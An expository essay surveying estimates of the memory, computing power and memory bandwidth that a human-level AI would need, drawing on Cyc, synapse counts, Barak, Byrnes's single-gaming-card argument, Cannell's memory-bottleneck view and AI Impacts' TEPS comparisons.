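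Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the job to take under a million "frames", or records of a concept. They cited three rough estimates of about that size. One came from multiplying 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each. For another, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky assumed that people add four entries an hour to long-term memory until adulthood, or about 800,000 in 200,000 hours. Lenat and Feigenbaum knew that counting synapses gave a much larger number, but they didn't know how to interpret it because nobody knew how synapses store memories.

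The Cyc project would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. Cyc would then contain enough knowledge to learn faster by reading than people could teach it by hand, and it would eventually make its own discoveries.

By 1995, after about 100 person-years of work, Cyc had about 100,000 concepts and 1 million handwritten rules and facts (Lenat, *CYC*, 1995). Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) reports that the system eventually grew to about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came.

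The labour needed per assertion gives a rough check on whether Cyc ever began to teach itself. If Cyc had learned to read, that labour should have fallen to almost nothing. But the team had entered about 10,000 assertions per person-year by 1995, and the average for the whole project was about 15,000, though the two counts may not measure quite the same thing.

Cyc did have some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that the company Lucid was selling it. The Cleveland Clinic used it to help find patients for clinical studies and give reasons for each choice, but this required adding new medical information and a new interface. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence, and adds that its company's secrecy made matters worse.

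### Entering knowledge and learning it

Cyc's failure is strong evidence against entering knowledge by hand, but much weaker evidence against the idea that intelligence needs a lot of knowledge. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) still agreed with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge, and thought the question was how to encode it. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Gary Marcus didn't expect anyone to use Cyc in place of a language model, but wrote that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done".

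Language models went back to something closer to Turing's notebook. Their developers write a fairly short training program and a large set of blank parameters, and training fills these in by predicting text, so nobody has to identify facts such as coke being worth less than metal. Lenat and Feigenbaum had listed bigger neural networks and programs that learn from scratch among the elegant solutions that AI researchers wished for but that wouldn't work in the real world. They were wrong about the method, but the success of models trained on so much text fits their principle quite well. It doesn't prove the principle, because the same training also made the models better at reasoning, so experiments that try to separate knowledge from reasoning are more informative.

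The method also affects how much memory a machine needs. Cyc's 30 million assertions would fit in 3 gigabytes if each took 100 bytes (a guess), while GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. A network like GPT-3 probably both uses its memory less efficiently than a list of facts and stores a lot that Cyc's staff never thought to write down, such as which phrases sound natural. Cyc shows that knowledge can be the hard part of building an intelligent machine even when storing it is easy. People who claim that memory hardware is the main requirement therefore need a further argument, and its modern supporters usually base theirs on the brain.

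### From synapses to terabytes

The modern argument treats each synapse as a stored weight, like a parameter in a neural network. One engineer, who works on chips for running such networks, made the calculation in an online discussion:

1. The brain has 68 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, which makes 6.8e13 synapses.
2. Each synapse has a strength, and the brain is so noisy that one byte is precise enough to record it.
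3. A machine that does what the brain does must store a separate number for every synapse.
4. It therefore needs 6.8e13 bytes, or 68 terabytes.

The engineer then compared this with the processing needed. If every synapse performs 1,000 operations a second, the brain performs 6.8e16 operations per second. In theory, 17 high-end AI processors could do that, though inefficiency could raise the number to as many as 48. But 48 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each hold only 3.84 terabytes, about 6% of the weights. Holding all the weights would take roughly 20 times as many processors, or 960. At $25,000 each, they would cost $24 million, and perhaps $50 million with the rest of the equipment.

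Better figures for the brain make memory look even more important. Neurons fire about once a second or less, so 1,000 operations per synapse per second is far too many. At one operation per synapse per second, the arithmetic would use less than 2% of a single processor's capacity, if the hardware could skip inactive synapses. The weights would still fill the memory of 850 processors. The assumed synapse count is also rather low. Studies of the cortex give a range of 1.8e14 to 8e14, which would require 180 to 800 terabytes at one byte per synapse.

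This argument depends on the premise that a machine must copy every synapse. As with FLOP/s, the brain may have far more memory than a machine needs. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that what a person has learned would fit in far less memory than copying every synapse would require.

A brain may need many synapses to store one piece of information because it can't send a stored number wherever it is needed. Suppose detecting an edge takes 10,000 weights, and the brain looks for edges in a million small patches of the visual field. If each patch has its own circuit, the brain needs 10 billion synapses to detect edges. A computer can store one set of 10,000 weights and apply it to every patch.

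The engineer replied that a machine that has to see in real time must process many patches at once, and that each of its processing units needs its own copy of the weights. This is true, but a processing unit is so much faster than a neuron that it can process thousands of patches in turn. A chip with 100 units would need 100 copies, or a million weights, which is still 10,000 times fewer than the brain's. The engineer eventually accepted that a machine probably wouldn't need exactly 68 terabytes, but did not accept that one gaming graphics card would be enough.

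A better defence of large memory is that spare capacity helps a machine learn, even if its finished knowledge would fit in much less space. In the formula that OpenAI researchers fitted to language models, a bigger network needs less data to reach the same loss. People seem to need very little data, since they grow up on about 1/300 as much language as GPT-3 trained on. Perhaps the brain can learn from so little data because it has so many synapses.

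If so, a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would need a lot of memory while it was learning, even if its knowledge could be compressed afterwards. This argument is reasonable but limited, because under the same formula even an infinitely large network needs a minimum amount of data to reach any given loss. A better learning method might also achieve the same result with fewer parameters. The argument makes a large memory plausible, but it doesn't support 68 terabytes or any other particular figure.

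### Barak's 10 to 100 trillion parameters

Researchers can also estimate the size of a human-level system from the performance of existing models. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), Boaz Barak asked how large a language model would have to be to work as an above-average employee in many jobs that people can do remotely. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that making models bigger would be enough.

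Barak started from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests on which scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Google's PaLM, one of the biggest models of the time, had about half a trillion parameters. He judged that solving all the tests would take at least ten times as many, or 5 trillion. One of the researchers behind the tests guessed that 1 to 10 trillion would give expert performance on 80% of the tasks.

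A job is harder than a test because mistakes accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing twenty steps without an error. Barak expected the last improvements in reliability to require especially large resources. An employee also has to remember what happened last week and last year, while GPT-3 could take in only about three pages of text at a time. Barak also mentioned an estimate of 100 trillion parameters for the brain, but he called it hand-wavy and saw no reason why a network's parameters should be equivalent to the brain's. He concluded that a model would need at least 10 to 100 trillion parameters, "though this is an extremely rough estimate".

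At one byte per parameter, that is 10 to 100 terabytes, close to the figure from counting synapses. This agreement means little, because both ranges are wide and Barak already knew the brain estimate. His evidence is also from 2022. Models can now take in hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, through better methods and more working memory rather than a hundredfold increase in parameters. Developers can also make a model more reliable by training it to check its work, so extrapolating from test scores probably overestimated the size required.

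Barak's calculations suggest that computing is the bigger obstacle. A model with more parameters also needs more training data, so the cost of training grows with the square of the model's size. He assumed that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million, which implies $50 billion for 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for 100 trillion. He also worried that training text would run out. Memory would have cost far less at 2022 prices. Even 100 terabytes would fit on 1,250 processors with 80 gigabytes each, which would cost about $31 million at the engineer's price.

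A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each input, which reduces the computing needed for training and inference but not the memory needed to hold the model. The smaller the share of its parameters a model uses, the more memory matters relative to computing.

### Whether cheap memory settles the matter

An obvious objection to this case is that memory is cheap to buy. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) took the top of Turing's range, 1e15 bits, as the most a brain could store, and estimated that this much hard drive space cost at most about $50,000 in 2017. The actual cost was even lower, because they applied a price of $0.05 per "Gb" to gigabits when that was roughly the price of a gigabyte. At $0.05 per gigabyte, 1e15 bits, or 125,000 gigabytes, would have cost $6,250.

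Turing faced a shortage of storage in 1947 that no longer exists. A few thousand dollars' worth of disks would now hold a byte for every synapse in a human brain. This is a good argument against the view that storage capacity alone is holding AI back.

It leaves out the time needed to read the disks. Twelve drives that each deliver 200 megabytes per second would need more than 14 hours to read 125 terabytes once, so a dense model of that size would produce fewer than two tokens a day. Fast memory costs far more than disk. At $0.05 per gigabyte, 68 terabytes of disk costs $3,400, while the engineer's 960 processors, which hold slightly more than that in fast memory, cost $24 million. Some of the difference pays for the processors' computing power, which a buyer who needs that much memory next to the processors also has to buy.

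Running many copies of a model takes less memory per copy when they share parameters. A server can hold one set of parameters and use it for many conversations at once, which brains can't do. This works as long as all the copies use the same stored knowledge. If each copy spends months learning a different job, the server has to store each copy's knowledge separately, and the memory needed grows with the number of copies. How fast it grows depends on whether a year on the job changes a large part of the network or adds a few megabytes of notes.

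A cheap disk also has to be filled with knowledge. Cyc's staff spent 2,000 person-years producing a few gigabytes at most, and Barak's larger model would have cost trillions of dollars to train.

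## The case that a single graphics card is enough

The engineer who wanted 960 processors was arguing with Byrnes, who thinks one gaming computer would probably be enough. Their exchange followed Byrnes's post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), which estimates the computing needed to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), but not to train it. By AGI, Byrnes means a system that can do original science as well as John von Neumann did. He assumes that people have known the right algorithm for about three years and have spent that time making it efficient, so his estimate is for an optimised system rather than the first one.

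He gave a 75% chance that a high-end gaming PC of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run the system at human speed. The 4090 performs about 8.3e13 FLOP/s and has 24 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 1,000 gigabytes per second. He gave an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC of 2033 could run the system at no less than a fifth of human speed. Ten more years of chip development and a speed requirement five times lower add only ten points to his odds, so he is mostly worried about being wrong by a huge factor, not a small one.

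Byrnes chose a gaming card because of its implications for regulation. A government can watch a few giant data centres, but it would be harder to watch the 130,000 of these cards that Nvidia had apparently already sold, mostly to individuals.

### One operation per spike

Byrnes treats the computing a brain does as an upper limit on what a good program would need. He thinks a small team could find the brain's most important tuning by trial and error, though some people expect programmers to lag far behind the brain for a long time because evolution has tuned it so finely. He doesn't expect programmers to discover much better methods than the brain's, but guesses that leaving out functions such as smell would save about half the work. Chips may save more because they can do things neurons can't. For example, he thinks the whole cerebellum is a workaround for slow nerve signals, a problem chips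 wouldn't have.

His speed estimate starts from Carlsmith's, which multiplies the number of spikes arriving at synapses by the FLOP needed to process each one.

| | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 to 1e15 | about 1e14 |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 to 1 | nearer 0.1 than 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 1e13 to 1e15 | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| FLOP per spike through a synapse | 1 to 100 | 1 |
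| Total FLOP/s | 1e13 to 1e17 | 1e13 to 1e14 |

Byrnes rejects the estimate of 1e15 synapses partly because one calculation behind it assumed that every neuron has the thousands of synapses that only some cortical neurons have. His own figure may be too low, since measurements of synapse density suggest 4e14 to 8e14 for the whole brain. But if neurons average only 0.16 spikes per second, as Lennie calculated, even 8e14 synapses give a total of 1.3e14 per second, just above the top of Byrnes's range.

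The choice of one FLOP per spike matters more. Most of a neuron's synapses sit on branches called dendrites. In a simplified model that Byrnes describes, part of a dendrite spikes only when all ten synapses in any one neighbouring group fire together. A program can represent this with an AND within each group and an OR between groups, which takes much less than one FLOP per spike.

The engineer objected that a synapse multiplies the incoming signal by its strength and adds the result to the neuron's voltage, so a machine has to do the same. Byrnes replied that if the model is right, adding up signals from distant synapses gives the wrong answer, because their voltages don't combine. He accepts that real neurons do other things, and that nobody knows which of them matter. Another critic, known as Davidad, argued for about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, which would come to 1e17 FLOP/s for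 the brain, or about 1,200 graphics cards.

Byrnes also argues that a program doesn't have to imitate neurons at all. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also get the answer by simulating the thousands of transistors and wires in a pocket calculator's chip, but this is orders of magnitude slower. Byrnes thinks that simulating neurons to get intelligence would be wasteful in the same way. Programmers who understood the brain's learning method could write it directly for a chip. He guesses, without giving a justification, that this might reduce the computing needed by a factor of 100.

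In 2025 he added a real example. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to make an exact software copy of it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, although rougher copies had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The exact copy needed 120 times the clock speed of the rougher ones, and the newer chip probably also did more work per clock cycle.

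The analogy shows that simulating every part is a bad way to estimate the minimum, but not how much a brain-like program would save. People who write console emulators know what the games are supposed to do, so they can tell which details to leave out. Nobody can yet do this for the cortex. Byrnes's own 2025 post, *Foom & Doom 1*, mentions dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers do.

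Applying the factor of 100 would lower the requirement to between 1e11 and 1e12 FLOP/s, making the card at least 80 times faster than necessary. Byrnes instead keeps the factor as a margin of safety and settles on 1e14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit, which is slightly more than the card's rated speed.

### Ten gigabytes of knowledge

Byrnes estimated how much a person has learned by comparison with GPT-3. He guessed that GPT-3's parameters, which take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each, would compress to about 100 gigabytes with little loss. He also guessed that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much information as any one person about subjects such as grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and entomology. Together, these guesses imply that a person has learned about 1 gigabyte, or roughly 1e10 bits.

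Brain scans and studies of brain damage give some idea of where the cortex stores this kind of knowledge. Byrnes estimated that at least 10% of the cortex mainly stores information that a language model also contains. If the rest of the cortex stores information at the same density, the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes. That is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which Byrnes finds plausible because the brain may need many synapses to use one piece of information in many calculations.

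As a check, he calculated that a person who permanently stored 100 bits per second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes, which seemed like a lot to him. He also considered whether the other 90% of the cortex might hold far more than the language areas, since it handles things like vision, hearing and movement. But he believed that existing programs for recognising speech, labelling images or controlling robots would each compress to less than a gigabyte, and he couldn't think of anything that would fill hundreds or thousands of gigabytes.

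The least certain number in this estimate is the guess that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much knowledge as a person. If it holds only about 40 times as much, the same calculation gives 25 gigabytes, slightly more than the card's memory. If it holds 10 times as much, the result is 100 gigabytes. Byrnes said he was open to arguments that his guess was far off.

One reader objected that the method was "essentially assuming the conclusion". It assumes that a language model of 2022 already stored everything needed for human-level language, but how much capacity human-level ability needs is the hardest part of the question. The reader doubted that the models of the time understood language as deeply as people do. If deeper understanding takes up more space, a person may store more information than GPT-3 while knowing fewer facts.

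Byrnes answered that people's main advantage over these models is the ability to work out how to do things they don't yet know how to do. He attributes this to how people learn, not to a bigger store of information. He accepts that some of the ability may come from stored knowledge about how to learn, but thinks most of it doesn't.

The objection is fair, because GPT-3 couldn't do what von Neumann did. Its size is good evidence of how much space its own abilities take up, but can't establish how much his would need. The check based on 100 bits per second avoids this problem because it doesn't involve language models. But that figure is only a guess about how fast people learn, so the check needs support from measurements of memory.

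### Whether the revised figure fits

In June 2024, Byrnes raised his limit from 10 gigabytes to 100 after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books. He left his odds unchanged because he had already allowed for errors of this size.

Ten gigabytes would fit on the card with 14 to spare, but 100 gigabytes would fill more than four cards. But the odds are for a whole gaming PC, which can keep the rest in its main memory or on disk. The usual connection between main memory and a graphics card of this generation carries roughly 30 gigabytes per second, so transferring the other 76 gigabytes would take about two and a half seconds. That is too slow for a program that has to read all its stored knowledge several times a second, but a program that needed only one new gigabyte at a time would wait about a thirtieth of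 a second for it.

Byrnes expects a mind to use only a small part of its knowledge at a time, and he illustrates this with an invented conversation. Alice asks Bob whether a painting reminds him of anything, and he can't think of anything. When she mentions a silly drawing of him that she made in eighth grade, he immediately sees the resemblance. If Bob's brain had compared the painting with everything he had ever seen, he wouldn't have needed the hint. Most of what people know therefore seems to go unused until a current thought leads to it. A program that worked like this could keep most of its knowledge off the graphics card, as long as it could find the right part quickly.

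The card also needs room for whatever the system is currently thinking about. Byrnes expects this to be comparatively small, since the neocortex has only about 20 billion neurons and a program could store a little information about each. But even one byte per neuron takes 20 gigabytes, which would leave almost no space for knowledge. His estimate therefore works only if the program can track something more compact than individual neurons, such as groups of neurons that act together. He considers that likely.

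The original figure supports the claim that one card has enough memory, though it leaves little room for working data. At the revised upper limit, the card would have to rely on the rest of the PC, and the system would reach human speed only if most of its knowledge could stay inactive. Byrnes also conceded that a system may need much more capacity to learn than to store what it has learned, in which case one that keeps learning would be even harder to fit.

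### Claims for even smaller machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has suggested far lower requirements. In a remark that Byrnes quotes, he said a superintelligence could probably fit human-equivalent intelligence, running at human speed, on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, perhaps with worse fine motor control. He wouldn't be surprised if the least hardware human programmers could manage with were a home computer from 1995, though getting close to that limit might take them a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes knew of no written justification for either claim.

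A 286 is too slow to see as well as a human. It ran at around 1e7 clock ticks per second, while the simple processing in the earlier camera example already takes 3e8 operations per second. It could still handle a much coarser picture, so its speed doesn't necessarily rule out human reasoning.

Memory is a more serious problem. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, about an eighth of what Turing guessed a machine would need for the imitation game. Byrnes suspects the world is too complicated for anyone to get by with so little stored knowledge. A program can sometimes work out a fact again instead of storing it, but he thinks a 286 would be too slow to do this often enough.

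In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), a written discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky gave a more general reason to distrust brain-based estimates. He pointed out that people know in detail how brains and computers use energy, so they can easily see that the amounts are almost unrelated. He expected that anyone who learned how a general intelligence uses computation would find the same about the amounts of computation. He did not share his specific ideas because he thought publishing correct ones would do harm. Ngo replied that learning more about how humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees had moved him away from Yudkowsky's position. If Yudkowsky is right that the brain is a poor guide, the first human-level system could need far more computing than a brain or far less, so his argument weakens estimates like Carlsmith's without making the 286 any more plausible.

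*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* tries to find a computer that is certainly too small. The Commodore 64, a home computer from the 1980s, had 64 kilobytes of memory, which is too little to hold a plain list of 10,000 English words. People typically know about 20,000 words and their meanings. The post also judges the Cray-1, a 1975 supercomputer with 8 megabytes of memory, to be probably too small, because late-1990s desktop computers were about as powerful and nobody has produced a general intelligence on one. That failure is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who allowed programmers centuries to find the right program.

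In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano made a more modest claim, that playing chess much better than any human takes a brain far smaller than an insect's. Byrnes checked this roughly and found it plausible, because a network like AlphaZero's has fewer than 50 million parameters and a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. But this compares only storage, and AlphaZero may well do more computation than a bee's brain. It applies many of the same parameters to every square of the board, so evaluating one position takes billions of operations, and it evaluates thousands of positions before a move.

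Christiano used chess to ask how efficiently people do science. He thought that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knew how much better. He found it conceivable that an intelligence no greater than a crow's, but designed for science and engineering, could outcompete people at both. Chess shows that a task can feel as if it uses a person's whole mind and still need only a small machine. But chess has fixed rules, and a program can practise it millions of times very cheaply. Scientists often must work out the rules from a few expensive experiments, so chess is only weak evidence that science could be done on a small machine too.

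### The forecasters' higher figure

By early 2023, when Byrnes wrote his post, 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted how much computing a human-level system would need five years after its first demonstration. Their median was 3e17 FLOP/s, about 3,600 times the speed of a 4090. The question, *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* (Aguirre, 2019), counts a system as human-level if it fully simulates a brain, passes a strong Turing test, or otherwise matches human intelligence, in each case at about human speed.

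In the comments on Metaculus, Byrnes found only one specific argument for such high numbers. It started from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit. If neurons come within a factor of a hundred or so of this limit, the brain's energy use implies an enormous amount of computation. Byrnes saw no reason to think neurons are that efficient. A nerve fibre uses energy along its whole length just to carry a spike, which involves no computation. Given the energy a typical spike in the cortex uses, the argument would require it to perform the equivalent of millions of FLOP.

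He suspected that many forecasters were extrapolating from existing methods and expected no important new algorithms. The forecasters' question also set a lower bar than his. An enormous language model might meet it by brute force, but he thought that matching von Neumann would require new ideas, which might then need much less hardware. The two estimates may describe different machines, so both could be right.

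### Doubts and later claims

Byrnes listed the ways he might be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thought the most likely was that researchers would miss an important principle that makes the brain efficient, compensate with more hardware, and still not have found the principle several years later. The second was a problem that nobody had thought of. The third was that his memory argument was confused and the system would need 10 to 100 terabytes of memory. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-like AI, had told him that training would take about 1,000 graphics cards because of memory, and Byrnes lowered his odds slightly in response. He gave little weight to a fourth possibility, that researchers would find an algorithm full of useless parts and fail to remove them.

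In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes went further, guessing that something like one gaming card could train a human-level system from scratch as well as run it. He expected this from a new kind of AI modelled on the brain, and didn't think language models would ever reach human level. He thought training would take a thousandth of the computing used to train language models in 2022, or about 2e22 FLOP if GPT-4 is the comparison.

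At its rated speed, a 4090 would need more than seven years for that much work. Byrnes thinks one card might take many months, so he seems to be counting on further savings, such as the factor of 100 from the calculator analogy. In practice, he expects researchers to use at least ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors and finish in a couple of weeks. His time estimates are much less secure than his claim about running the system, which didn't need the factor of 100.

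One reader replied that early versions of any new method would be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much computing as a human lifetime to match top experts. So someone with a big cluster would have a system that could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. This is an objection to Byrnes's view of how the technology will arrive, but it is compatible with his view of what an optimised system would eventually need.

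In July 2026 Byrnes added a note on the common belief that language models become more efficient through a long series of small improvements. He thinks the belief is somewhat misleading, and that where it is true, the reasons are specific to language models. So he doesn't expect a brain-like system to need years of such improvements before it can run on a small machine.

Small open models, which anyone can download, support part of Byrnes's case. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* mentions that by 2023 some language models ran on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but does much better on exam-style tests of general knowledge. At two bytes per parameter it takes up 16 gigabytes, so fits on a 4090. GPT-3 evidently used its memory very inefficiently, as Byrnes had assumed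 when he compressed it.

But Meta trained this small model with about 50 times as much text and roughly twice as much computing as GPT-3. The larger versions it released did better, as bigger models still do with present methods. No model that fits on one gaming card comes close to matching von Neumann. Byrnes's odds are for an algorithm that nobody has found yet, so these results don't refute them, and small language models can't confirm them either.

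## The case that reading memory fast enough is the limit

A graphics card can have enough FLOP/s and gigabytes for a model and still run it slowly, because every stored number has to move from the memory chips to the processor before it can be used. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck, after John von Neumann, who in 1945 described a computer with its memory separate from its arithmetic unit. Jacob Cannell, whose criticism led Byrnes to lower his odds slightly, thinks the bottleneck largely determines what hardware a human-level system will need.

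According to Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), a graphics processor of that year could do up to 1e15 low-precision operations per second when multiplying matrices, but could fetch only about 1e12 bytes per second from its memory. To run at full speed, it had to do about 1,000 operations on each byte it fetched. In earlier decades, when computers did one operation at a time, the ratio of operations to bytes was close to one to one.

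Whether a program can do 1,000 operations for each byte it reads depends on the job. A neural network does two operations per weight for each input, so if it runs B inputs through a layer together, it does 2B operations for each weight it reads. With one-byte weights, it needs to run about 500 inputs together to reach 1,000 operations per byte.

Training easily supplies that many, and a language model can also read a long question all at once. But it must write its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. If a 4090 had room for GPT-3 at one byte per parameter, the arithmetic for one token would take about 4 milliseconds and reading the parameters would take 175 milliseconds. The arithmetic units would be idle about 98% of the time. This fits commercial pricing, since according to Cannell, commercial models cost three to ten times as much per token written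 as per token read.

One way to reduce the delay is to have a small model predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass through its parameters. This often makes generating text two or three times as fast, but most of the gap remains.

### Why arithmetic outran memory

Geometry is part of the cause. Cannell points out in *Brain Efficiency* that making a chip's features ten times smaller lets engineers fit 100 times as many transistors on it, but at most ten times as many wires leading off it. The arithmetic happens on the chip and most of the memory is elsewhere, so each generation of chips tends to widen the gap between how fast a chip can compute and how fast it can read memory.

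*The Memory Wall Limits Everything*, an unsigned article, compares two of Nvidia's data-centre processors, the P100 of 2016 and the H100 of 2022. Arithmetic speed at 16-bit precision rose 46-fold, while memory capacity rose fivefold and the direct links between processors went from 160 to 900 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth rose slightly less than capacity, from about 0.73 to 3.35 terabytes per second, so the H100 has to do about ten times as much arithmetic per byte read from memory to run at full speed. Some of the gain in arithmetic speed comes from special matrix circuits that the P100 lacked, and a program that does two operations per weight gets little benefit from them.

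Putting the memory on the processor chip would make reading faster, but according to the same article, that kind of memory costs hundreds of dollars per gigabyte. High-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers and mounted beside the processor, costs $10 to $20 per gigabyte, and ordinary memory costs a few dollars. At those prices, high-bandwidth memory for the engineer's 68 terabytes of synapses would cost $0.7 to $1.4 million, while his 960 processors cost $24 million. A machine with fewer processors, each with more memory, could in principle be much cheaper, but only a limited amount of memory fits close enough to each processor.

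Moving data also takes energy. Cannell estimates that all the synapses in a brain store 1e15 bits, and calculates that moving that much data the 3 centimetres between a graphics processor and its memory takes about 3,000 joules. Doing this 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A brain runs on 10 or 20 watts, partly because each synapse both stores a weight and applies it, so only the neurons' spikes have to travel. There are about 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses.

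The 300-kilowatt figure is high because neurons fire about once a second or less. A program that fetched weights only for neurons that had just fired would need 3 kilowatts at most. Byrnes also doubts that energy matters much. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would cost $2 an hour to run, less than the minimum wage where he lives.

Cannell expects human-level AI to need either new ways of running big neural networks on graphics processors or "neuromorphic" chips, which store data and do arithmetic in the same place, as synapses do. In 2023 he thought such chips were roughly a decade away.

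People who try to copy brains in software already run into the problem. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, conclude that for brains of mammalian size the main hardware bottlenecks are now memory capacity and the connections between processors, rather than raw processing power. A single graphics processor can simulate an insect's entire nervous system, and large clusters have run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, though with much simplified neurons. But an emulation has to keep every synapse to reproduce the brain's own workings. The optimised program Byrnes has in mind would not have to, so the report's conclusion is much better evidence about copying brains than about matching their abilities.

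### A hundred cards for 1e14 synapses

Cannell accepted Byrnes's estimate of about 1e14 spikes through synapses per second, but not his conclusion that one 4090 could handle them. The card reaches its rated speed only on dense matrices, which have a useful number in every position. Each neuron connects to a small share of its neighbours, so a dense matrix describing a brain would be mostly zeros. Cannell assumed at least ten positions for every real synapse, or 1e15 in total, and 100 updates per second. That comes to 1e17 FLOP/s, nearly all of it multiplication by zero, which would take about 1,200 cards.

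A program could instead skip the zeros and fetch a weight only when a spike arrives. It would then do about one operation per byte, so 1e14 spikes per second would require reading 1e14 bytes per second. A 4090 can read 1e12 bytes per second, so Cannell concluded that the job would take 100 of them, although the arithmetic alone would need little more than one.

But 100 cards hold only 2.4 terabytes. At one byte each, 1e14 weights take up 100 terabytes, which would fill about 4,200 cards. Even at one bit each, they would fill about 520. On Cannell's assumptions, a brain-sized network would therefore reach the limit on memory capacity well before the limit on bandwidth.

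His other estimates agree with this. *Brain Efficiency* says one graphics processor of 2021 could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized circuit at the brain's slow speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Holding the circuit would take about 1,000 processors, which could then run 1,000 copies of it. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, he expects early human-level AI to need 100 to 1,000 high-end processors, with the amount of memory and its bandwidth as the main constraints.

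An RTX 4090 graphics card can read its entire memory about 42 times per second. A program will run out of memory capacity before bandwidth unless it reads each stored number more often than that. A synapse that carries one spike per second is well below this threshold. A dense language model reads every parameter for every token, so it reaches the threshold at about 42 tokens per second.

A given amount of power can move only so many bytes per second, so a system can read a small memory very often or a huge one rarely. Cannell argues that the huge memory is better for a learner, which has to store what it has experienced. This could explain why brains are slow and large, but it also makes memory capacity harder for a computer to match than reading speed.

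### Counting the brain's messages

AI Impacts compared the internal communication of brains and computers using a benchmark called traversed edges per second (TEPS). It measures how fast a computer can move through a very large graph, which is a set of points joined by lines called edges. The computer does hardly any arithmetic, but it has to keep fetching data from unpredictable places, often on other processors.

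A brain is also a graph, with neurons as the points and synapses as the edges. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* counts one traversed edge each time a spike crosses a synapse. It multiplies 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, which gives 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) describes this as higher than the supercomputers of the time, by no more than a factor of ten. That much communication then cost $4,700 to $170,000 per hour, and AI Impacts guessed that the price would fall below $100 per hour in seven to fourteen years, or between 2022 and 2029.

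The eight supercomputers that AI Impacts compared could follow a median of 1.9e9 graph edges per second (TEPS) for every 1e12 FLOP/s, or about 500 FLOP per edge. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike through a synapse, and Byrnes allows one. If either is right, a supercomputer with just enough communication capacity to match a brain would have far more arithmetic capacity than it needed.

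AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* uses the ratio in the other direction to convert the brain's TEPS into 9e15 to 3.4e17 FLOP/s, at least nine times Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15. The conversion assumes that brains have the same balance of arithmetic and communication as supercomputers, an assumption AI Impacts says it has not investigated. Cannell's argument implies that they don't, so the result is better read as the FLOP/s of a supercomputer that matches the brain's communication than as an estimate of the brain's own FLOP/s.

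TEPS probably somewhat overstates how hard the task is. The benchmark's edges run all over the machine, while many of a neuron's connections are to its near neighbours. A programmer could keep those neighbours on the same chip, and could store each neuron's outgoing connections side by side so that a spike triggers one long read instead of thousands of scattered ones. The estimate also assumes that a machine has to send a message for every spike through every synapse, and Byrnes rejects that assumption.

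### Whether a fast circuit has to be large

Byrnes's main defence is that a person's knowledge takes up only 10 gigabytes, or 100 at his revised upper limit, so a card can read it quickly. Cannell agrees that the brain probably stores much less than 1e14 bytes of real information, but he thinks this is irrelevant because a circuit that runs efficiently is never compact.

His example is software that stores a three-dimensional scene. A neural network can learn to give the colour and density at any point, so its parameters are a heavily compressed copy of the scene. But the program has to run the whole network for every point, which takes about 2 million FLOP if the network has a million parameters. A table that divides the scene into 1,024 cells along each side needs only one look-up per point, but it has over a billion entries. A tree that repeatedly halves the space in each direction reaches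 the right cell in ten steps. It saves some room by not subdividing empty regions, but is still much bigger than the network.

Cannell thinks the brain uses larger, faster circuits than language models do. He thinks the language areas of the cortex compute mostly the same thing as a language model, but with many more connections, few of which are active at once. Compressing a brain's 1e14 synapses into 10 gigabytes would therefore greatly increase the computing needed for each thought.

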